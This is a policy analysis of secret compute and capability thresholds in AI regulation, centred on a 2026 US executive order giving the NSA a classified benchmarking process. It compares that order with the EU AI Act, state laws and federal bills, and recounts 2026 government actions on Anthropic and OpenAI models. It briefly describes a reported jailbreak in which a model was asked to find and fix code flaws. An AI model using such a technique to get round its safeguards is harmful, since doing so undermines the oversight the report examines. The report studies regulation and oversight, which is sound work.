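# Confidential setting of compute and capability thresholds in AI regulation

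## What a threshold does and which parts of it can be secret

A threshold in AI regulation determines whether a rule applies to a given model or firm. Regulators need one because most AI systems are small and pose no danger on a national scale. Requiring the maker of a spam filter to test it for hacking ability, for example, would burden the maker without protecting anyone. The duty has to begin somewhere between the spam filter and the most capable models, and the value at which it begins is the cut-off. A cut-off is set on a measurable quantity, such as the size of a training run or the score on a test.

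The best-known thresholds of the early 2020s were public numbers, written into the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) instead uses a classified benchmarking process to decide the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By early August the White House had finished a companion document, a voluntary framework for giving the government access to such models before release. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would learn the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, and on 30 October the government replied that it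 would release none of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to fit a large body of data, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations performed over the whole training process.

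For the common type of large language model there is a simple approximation, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend to developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13):

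6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer chooses both inputs before training starts, so it can do this calculation before it has a model. The Commission's other formula estimates the same figure from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed in actual use. With the Commission's sample values for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, half of them used), the run above needs about 57 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for a little over three months. A developer has to plan a run of that size, so the Commission expects it to make the estimate before the large training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the result is above the threshold.

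The answer is still approximate. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so this model's true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^26. Its developer can be sure that the model is far above 10^25, but not that it is above 10^26. The figure also depends on which computing is counted. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten must count the computing for all 100. It need not count the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would leave out all computing after the main training run, arguing that later work usually adds little and is hard to track.

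A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and officials or companies usually use tests to determine whether a model has reached it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Some capability thresholds are relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category because a competitor has released a better one.

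A developer cannot test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, for example with a hacking exercise, until the model exists. It can forecast the result, and the Commission accepts forecast benchmark scores from a developer who argues that its model should not count as high-risk. But a forecast can be wrong in the cases that matter, when a model turns out better at something than its developer expected. Further training after the test can also make the result out of date.

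Compute is too rough a guide to danger to be the only basis for thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists its familiar defects: models for different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, and compute doesn't measure how many people will use the model or for what. Heim and Koessler accept most of these criticisms. They propose using compute as an early first filter, since it takes little effort to apply, and then using capability tests to determine which precautions a developer must take.

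Heim and Koessler also hold that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, is less confident because developers can plan a run to stay under the threshold, or add abilities afterwards with methods that use little compute. Heim and Koessler's own figures partly support this objection. They cite estimates that improvements after the main run can strengthen a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning, one of the main methods, usually takes around 1% of the compute used in the original run.

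The difference in timing matters a good deal for secrecy. A developer can use a formula and its compute budget to work out where it stands against a public compute threshold, but it has to ask about a classified capability threshold because it has neither the test nor the pass mark. The first purpose of the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 is to let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered.

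### Seven things a government can withhold

"Secret threshold" is a loose phrase, because a threshold has several parts and a government can publish some while hiding others.

- The quantity measured may be public only in outline. Anyone can read in the US order that the benchmarks concern "advanced cyber capabilities". Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics, so outsiders do not know whether the tests reward finding flaws in software, exploiting them, or something else.
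- The cut-off is the value on that scale. The EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP is in the statute, and the US government has published no counterpart for covered frontier models.
- Test items are the tasks themselves, for instance a program with a hidden flaw that the model has to find. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is a critic of the order but grants the reason for classifying its benchmark: adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government is able to detect.
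- The method of scoring turns what the model did into a result. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network once in ten attempts. Whether it passes depends on how many attempts the examiners allow, which tools they supply and whether one success is enough. The Commission's rules on discarded samples and error margins are the equivalent for compute, and they are public.
- A designation is the official decision that a particular model is over the threshold. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that they took part, as CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted its Astra model. From that the public knows that OpenAI asked for a review, and not how the NSA classed the model.
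- Results are the scores behind a designation. Under the order, officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses.
- The identity of the decider is the one item on which the US order is open, since it names the Director of the NSA and the officials whom the Director must consult. The formal decider is not always the whole story. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that the investor David Sacks, who had left a White House post in March, was instrumental in delaying the order until the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. That influence bore on the order itself and not on any later designation, but no reader of the order could have learned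 of it there.

Some of these parts are hard to keep secret when others are public. For example, a regulator might keep a compute cut-off secret but announce every designation. If it designates a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP but not one trained with 3 × 10^25, anyone who can estimate the two figures can roughly locate the cut-off, and each further announcement narrows the range. To keep such a number secret, a regulator must also hide its designations or base them on a mixture of test scores that outsiders cannot reconstruct.

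A regulator can quite easily publish its criteria and keep its tests secret, as a school publishes the syllabus and the pass mark but keeps the questions secret until the morning of the exam. De Mooy wants something similar for AI. Officials would state publicly which kinds of capability lead to designation, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA Director decides, but would keep the detailed benchmarks classified. She would put a public screen before these benchmarks, a published and easily measured line that triggers a closer and possibly confidential assessment. She judges the arrangement by whether a developer can predict, before a training run ends, that its model will face review.

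### Secrecy in drafting and secrecy in force

The timing of the secrecy matters as much as which part of a threshold is secret. Officials in most countries work on drafts in private, and the usual defence, that advisers speak more freely and nobody has to follow a draft, is reasonable enough. Once the rule applies, people have to act on it, so keeping it secret needs a different defence.

Thresholds can be drafted in public. The Commission held a public consultation on its compute guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025. Besides the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the guidelines contain a lower cut-off of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language or images will normally count as "general-purpose". Developers could see that the consultation draft had used a different figure for this cut-off and why the Commission changed it. Several of the small models behind the original figure were research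 projects by non-commercial groups, which the Commission did not think the law should reach.

The US records include examples of both drafting secrecy and lasting secrecy. Bot Mutiny, a small news site that went through the government's index of withheld documents, lists a seven-page draft, dated 24 May 2026, of an executive order on AI security. The government withheld the draft under Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects internal deliberation and legal advice. This is drafting secrecy, and it did not keep the signed order from the public. The index also lists the finished framework, dated 31 July, which the government withheld under both Exemption 5 and national security grounds. Secrecy about the framework is lasting because it covers the document developers are meant to use.

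The government was evidently applying some version of its rules while it was still writing them. According to the same index, officials began writing to AI companies on 25 June about which "trusted partners" could have early access to a covered model, five weeks before the date on the framework. This greatly weakens the argument that nobody has to follow a draft.

### Classified and unpublished

The law withholds classified material on national security grounds and opens it only to people with clearance. Unpublished material has no such status, and officials can show it to whomever they choose. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) relies on this difference. The organisation told the court that it wanted only the procedure around the classified benchmarks and thresholds, not the benchmarks and thresholds themselves.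 It also quoted a White House official who said in August that the material was unclassified but declined to share it.

By October the government had changed its position and was citing Exemption 1, which covers classified information, among its grounds for withholding the framework. Officials may have classified the document between August and October, or the official in August may have spoken imprecisely. The public record does not show which. The Information confirmed the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

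Classification and unpublished rules keep information from different people. Classification can keep it from some of a company's own staff. Hickok points out that developers without clearance may not learn how their own model scored. With unpublished rules, some companies know more than others. Semafor, in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, reported that officials had briefed a handful of firms, and that people in the industry expected others to stay out of the voluntary reviews because they knew too little about them. Unpublished rules are also much easier to disclose, since officials can release them at any time without declassifying anything.

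### What each kind of evidence can settle

Direct evidence on secret thresholds is scarce because most of the people who could compare such a threshold with its results are the ones keeping it secret. Legal texts show who may set a threshold and what that person must publish, but not how anyone uses the power. The 2026 record does concern use, but it covers only half a year and relies on unnamed officials and a complaint that gives one party's side.

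Researchers can use formal models to prove, for example, that a hidden threshold reduces gaming under given assumptions about what firms know and want. Gaming means meeting the letter of a test without reducing the risk behind it. The proof doesn't show whether AI developers fit those assumptions, but data on how firms behave can help answer that. Economists can count how many firms crowd just below a published threshold, a pattern called bunching, but such data usually come from other industries and seldom include a hidden threshold for comparison.

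Regulators have decades of experience with confidential rules in encryption, nuclear and chemical security, and bank supervision, but what they measure in those fields has often changed more slowly than AI has. Court rulings determine what a government must disclose or explain. They do not test whether disclosure makes a rule work better, and a ruling on a binding rule may not apply to a voluntary framework. Studies of decision procedures come closest to addressing legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected accept someone's right to decide even when they dislike the result. Experiments can isolate how a deadline or an explanation affects that acceptance, but their participants usually have far less to lose than a company waiting to release a finished model.

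## What the legal texts say about who sets the line

Legal texts on AI thresholds differ in what officials measure, who decides, the deadline for deciding, what the government publishes, and how anyone can challenge or update a decision. The table compares Executive Order 14409 with the main texts that contain published numbers. One of these, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House in July, and the table uses that version.

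| Text and status in December 2026 | Quantity and cut-off | Who decides | Deadlines | What becomes public | Challenge and updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | "Advanced cyber capabilities"; no public cut-off | NSA Director, after consulting others | 1 August 2026 for threshold and framework; none for a designation | No duty to publish; assessments go to developers "as appropriate" | No enforceable rights under the order; no review date |
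| EU AI Act (in force) | Above 10^25 FLOP, or the criteria in Annex XIII | Lawmakers chose the figure; the Commission designates | Developer notifies within two weeks | Figure, criteria, list of models | Rebuttal, reassessment, EU courts; the Commission can amend the figure |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Lawmakers chose the figures; developers apply them to themselves | California: yearly advice on the definitions, due from 1 January 2027 | Figures; developers' safety frameworks | A court, if the state sues; lawmakers amend |
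| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | President, then the Secretary of Commerce | 90 days for reporting to begin | Figures | Commerce to update regularly |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Above 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending | Congress, then an Under Secretary of Commerce | Review every two years | Figures; each review and its basis | Public rulemaking; increases only |

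All of these texts except the 2026 order contain a number that a developer can look up. In the EU and California, lawmakers chose the number and each developer compares its own training run with it, so officials need to step in only for exceptions and violations. Under the 2026 order, the government sets the line and also has to tell each developer whether a model crosses it.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

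Section 3 gives three department heads 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set the threshold. They must develop the classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold under 3(a), and design the voluntary framework under 3(b) by the same date. The three are the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, who heads the Defense Department and acts through the NSA Director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

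It is unclear who leads this work. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes a consortium of agencies led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the NSA first for the benchmarking process and the Treasury first for the framework for companies to disclose their models. The order itself simply lists the Treasury first.

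Only one sentence in the section gives a decision to a single person: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with several other officials. It is unclear which determination this means, because the order describes two. The text just before it refers to determining "the threshold", in which case the Director would set the cut-off for all models. Just after it, 3(b) lets developers ask the government "to determine whether model(s) under development meet the designation", in which case the Director would rule on each model.

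The grammar suggests that the Director determines the threshold, since that is the only determination mentioned by that point. But on that reading, nobody in particular is responsible for classifying individual models. The order refers only to "the Federal Government", so a developer with a borderline model would not know whose judgement it was asking for. If the Director has both powers, nothing in the text prevents the Director from moving the line with a particular model in mind, and outsiders who can see neither the line nor the model's score would have no way of noticing. The think tank IAPS listed several consequential questions that the order leaves unanswered, including how the government will decide which systems qualify.

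The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the head of CISA and, "as appropriate", other Defense Department representatives. None of them has a veto, because in US legal drafting a duty to consult normally means only that an official has to ask for views. Drafters who want to require agreement usually write "with the concurrence of". The list does not include the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main civilian testing body. The three departments must consult Commerce on section 3 as a whole, so the center has a say in designing the process but is not assured one in the Director's decision.

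The 60-day deadline applies to the threshold and the framework. The order sets no time limit for a ruling on an individual model, no date for reviewing the threshold, and no consequence if officials are late. Officials must "maintain" the benchmarking process, which presumably includes revising it as models improve, but they choose the schedule.

Section 2 required CISA to issue guidance by 2 July to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including, "where appropriate", covered frontier models. But the term "covered frontier models" was not due to be defined until 1 August. The passage also shows that coverage, besides burdening developers, identifies models that the government wants defenders to have.

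The order does not make clear whether the threshold itself is classified. It applies the word "classified" to the "benchmarking process". The threshold is covered if determining it is part of that process, but "determine the threshold" can also be read as a separate task for the agencies, in which case nothing in the order classifies the result. The practical difference may be small, since outsiders could learn little from a pass mark on a secret test, and the mark might be sensitive anyway. Still, on the second reading, officials could publish a description of the threshold in words without departing from the order.

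The duty to share assessments is also narrow, because it covers only the results of testing a model. The order does not require the cut-off to be shared with anyone, and it lets officials judge what is appropriate.

Section 3(b) does not classify the framework, a point Protect Democracy's suit relies on. Its confidentiality terms favour developers by making the government's access to a covered model subject to nondisclosure, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections. These terms keep a company's model from leaking out of the government but do not cover the government's own procedure. Officials had to design the framework "with AI developers", so at least some private companies had to know what was in it. Section 3(b) therefore did not require officials to withhold the framework from everyone else, and they chose to do so later.

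The government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that receive early access. Those partners may have the model for weeks before the public does. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered the government only a week would still be taking part under the order.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the government keeps any powers it has under other laws. Section 5(c), a clause found in most executive orders, provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer that thinks the Director misjudged its model therefore can't sue under the order, which also sets up no internal appeal. Claims under statutes remain possible, as Protect Democracy's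 suit under the Freedom of Information Act shows.

The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials set narrow criteria for covered models. Outsiders might notice a large company's absence, but with a classified process they would have little chance of noticing that the criteria were too narrow.

### Published thresholds in Europe and the US states

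The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models by capability and uses training compute as a proxy. Under Article 51, a model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer can contest this presumption by arguing, in the notification it must send within two weeks, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as carrying systemic risk.

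The Commission can still designate a model below the figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The annex gives no weights for the criteria, so developers can't calculate whether a model will be designated, but they can see what the Commission will consider, whereas they can't see what is in the NSA's benchmarks.

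The EU law also provides ways to undo or revise a decision. A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. It can also challenge the designation in the EU courts. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine them from August 2026.

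Confidentiality in the EU system mostly covers the evidence used to classify models. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain in applying the law. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a current list of models with systemic risk, although the Commission may leave out confidential business information. The public can therefore learn that a model has been classified as having systemic risk without seeing the training records behind that decision.

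California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is simpler because no official designates developers. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year has extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. If a developer wrongly believes it is below a threshold and the state's attorney general sues, a judge decides the question. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

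SB 53 is also unusual in setting criteria for revising its threshold. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first criterion is close to the standard De Mooy proposes for the NSA's process, that a developer should be able to predict a review before its training run ends. A classified capability threshold would do badly on all three criteria, and worst on outside verification.

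New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures but is not yet in force. *United States*, a survey by the lawyer Jonathan Tam of the requirements facing AI developers, gives its starting date as January 2027, a year after California's. Illinois also has a frontier law, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the three states' laws are similar in kind and centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

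California may soon add a different type of trigger. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported in November that Governor Gavin Newsom wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if the threat is immediate and the developer is unable or unwilling to control it. Developers could not work out in advance whether they met that condition, because someone would have to judge the danger at the time.

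The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the government on models above that figure, and on models above 10^23 if their training data were mainly biological sequences. The Secretary also had to define better technical conditions and update them regularly, and the two figures applied until those conditions were defined. Having provisional public figures let the reporting duty begin before that work was finished. The 2026 order has no such figure, so developers had no threshold to go by while officials were still writing one. Trump revoked the earlier order on 20 January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in the state laws and in several federal bills.

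### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three federal bills as serious proposals for frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by early December.

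The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the 10^26 count, as well as the original run, so a developer could not stop just short of the line and add the rest afterwards. Two further tiers depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and a licensed outside organisation would have to assess it. Because a developer must meet both conditions to enter a tier, a start-up that had spent $5 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would not count as large.

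An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these figures by regulation but not lower them. This fits poorly with the bill's instruction to take account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The drafters evidently had in mind cheaper computing, which is a reason to raise it because more and more harmless models pass a fixed number. An Under Secretary who concluded that dangerous models now needed only 5 × 10^25 operations would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

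To raise a threshold, the Under Secretary would have to propose the change publicly, take comments, and publish the final rule at least 180 days before it took effect. Every two years, the Under Secretary would also have to decide whether an increase was warranted and post the decision and its basis on the department's website. Of the texts compared here, this bill imposes the fullest duty to explain a threshold, and the duty applies even when the threshold stays the same.

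These provisions may not survive, because Trahan is rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had released a summary of the new version but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, an earlier draft by the same two members that excluded different developers. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a privacy think tank, points out that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. In California and New York, revenue matters only for the heavier duties. Under the draft, a laboratory with little revenue could therefore have trained a model of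 any size without becoming a frontier developer. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to a news report on ArcaMax.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would set up a full licensing system. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the Trump administration already does, even though section 3(c) of the order bars licensing.

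Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Its three sponsors are still taking comments on the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise due process and a law that adapts as the technology changes, but give no threshold. Hashim and colleagues' comparison gives no threshold for either bill.

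The SAFE AI draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them, and to keep to those limits. The limits could differ between companies, and a company might want its own kept secret because it might reveal research plans. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once.

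Two less prominent bills deal more directly with the combination of public rules and secret testing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would separate drawing the line from reviewing the models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the Commerce Department would write regulations on which models are covered, in coordination with the NSA and others, and the NSA would then examine each covered model before release. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Executive Order 14409 has no such provision, although a voluntary system has less need of one because a developer can always withdraw.

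The other is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would run standardised evaluations of these models, and some of the evaluations would be classified. The compute threshold is a public screen in the sense used earlier, because a developer would know from its compute budget that it faced testing. The classified part would begin only after that.

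A few proposals set thresholds in dollars instead of operations. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system if its training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Dollar and compute thresholds can cover similar models at first. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 57 million chip-hours in the earlier trillion-parameter example would cost about $115 million, just over the Act's cost threshold. At $1 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $57 million and fall below it. As computing gets cheaper, a public dollar threshold can therefore cover fewer models of a given size even if the dollar figure never changes.

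### Thresholds that developers publish themselves

Developers also publish their own capability thresholds in the safety policies mentioned earlier. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging among lawmakers that companies should have to write and publish safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to include in their frameworks the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the July FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement.

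Some of these thresholds cover the same subjects as the NSA's. For instance, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. This definition shows the public what sort of ability the company worries about without revealing test items. It is also loose, because OpenAI decides what counts as "many" and how good the defences have to be. OpenAI can also rewrite the definition.

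SB 53 limits that freedom slightly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA Director to give such reasons for changing or withholding the threshold.

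## The classified US threshold in practice, May to December 2026

Most public information about the US threshold dates from before it was set. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until 1 August to decide which models it covered, but officials had already intervened in two companies' releases in June. Only events after 1 August can show how a finished, classified threshold works, and much less public information exists about those months.

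A single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, prompted the executive order. Anthropic announced it in April and gave it only to selected partners, such as large technology companies and banks. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). On 19 May the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI and other companies on the planned order, according to Reuters, citing The Information (*White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, 2026).

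### The leaked draft and the June order

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. The draft leaked the same week, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The draft would have given the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

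The threshold provisions hardly changed. The May draft already made the benchmarking process classified, gave agencies 60 days to set the threshold and left "such a determination" to the NSA Director, so the ambiguity about which determination that means dates from May at the latest. The reported objections were not about these provisions. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of the US lead over China. Gizmodo relays Politico's reports that David Sacks warned Trump that reviews could slow innovation and that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that the leading chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony.

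The public knows that the review period shrank by two-thirds only because someone leaked the draft. The government later withheld another draft, dated 24 May, so the public doesn't know what else officials considered in the 12 days before the signing.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that the signed order was a step in the right direction but gave too much discretion to the NSA Director. Londoño worried that the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, and gave Anthropic as the example. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The two sides were still in court.

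### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the signing, the government acted against Anthropic, using not the new order but export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June suspending access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The two were versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had more safeguards, while Mythos went to a restricted group.

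The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of one. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and concluded that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the technique was as harmless as Anthropic thought.

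The two sides had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in use has some weakness. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that Amazon had alerted the government to the problem. One of its sources thought officials might not have imposed export controls if a common severity scale had existed. Anthropic later proposed to write such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

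The Commerce Department acted by unpublished letter, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, as National Law Review noted. The letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on controls meant for foreign military intelligence. The department had used a private letter for chips in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The only public record of that letter was Nvidia's own filing to investors. The new letter was the first known use of export controls on a frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

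A published regulation from January 2025 had already created an export control category for the weights (the trained parameters) of advanced closed models, which developers keep on their own systems. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation, but it never removed the text. Rather than apply it, officials restricted Anthropic's models by a private letter that, as far as anyone has reported, rested on other grounds.

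The government lifted the restrictions in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. A second unpublished letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with additional safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. He didn't say what the model had failed before or passed since, so other developers could learn little about how to avoid similar restrictions.

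Anthropic still changed its conduct, saying it would give federal authorities its frontier models before release to test for weaknesses and would assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If the report is right, the company refused a request, received an order, and then promised to cooperate.

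### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the date of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies instead of the public. Quartz (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for a staggered release, together with the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation.

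Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI accepted the limits but objected to them as a long-term arrangement. It said it was working with the administration on the framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

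OpenAI reached a different conclusion from the government when it applied its own published threshold. The company tested Sol, the strongest of the three versions, against the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below Critical. Officials may reasonably want a lower bar than the one a company sets for itself, and OpenAI conceded that no benchmark threshold captures every way people might use a model, so the difference doesn't show that the government was wrong. But outsiders can't tell whether officials applied a lower cut-off, used different tests or had no cut-off. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, suspected there was no cut-off and told Politico that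 the approvals were "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

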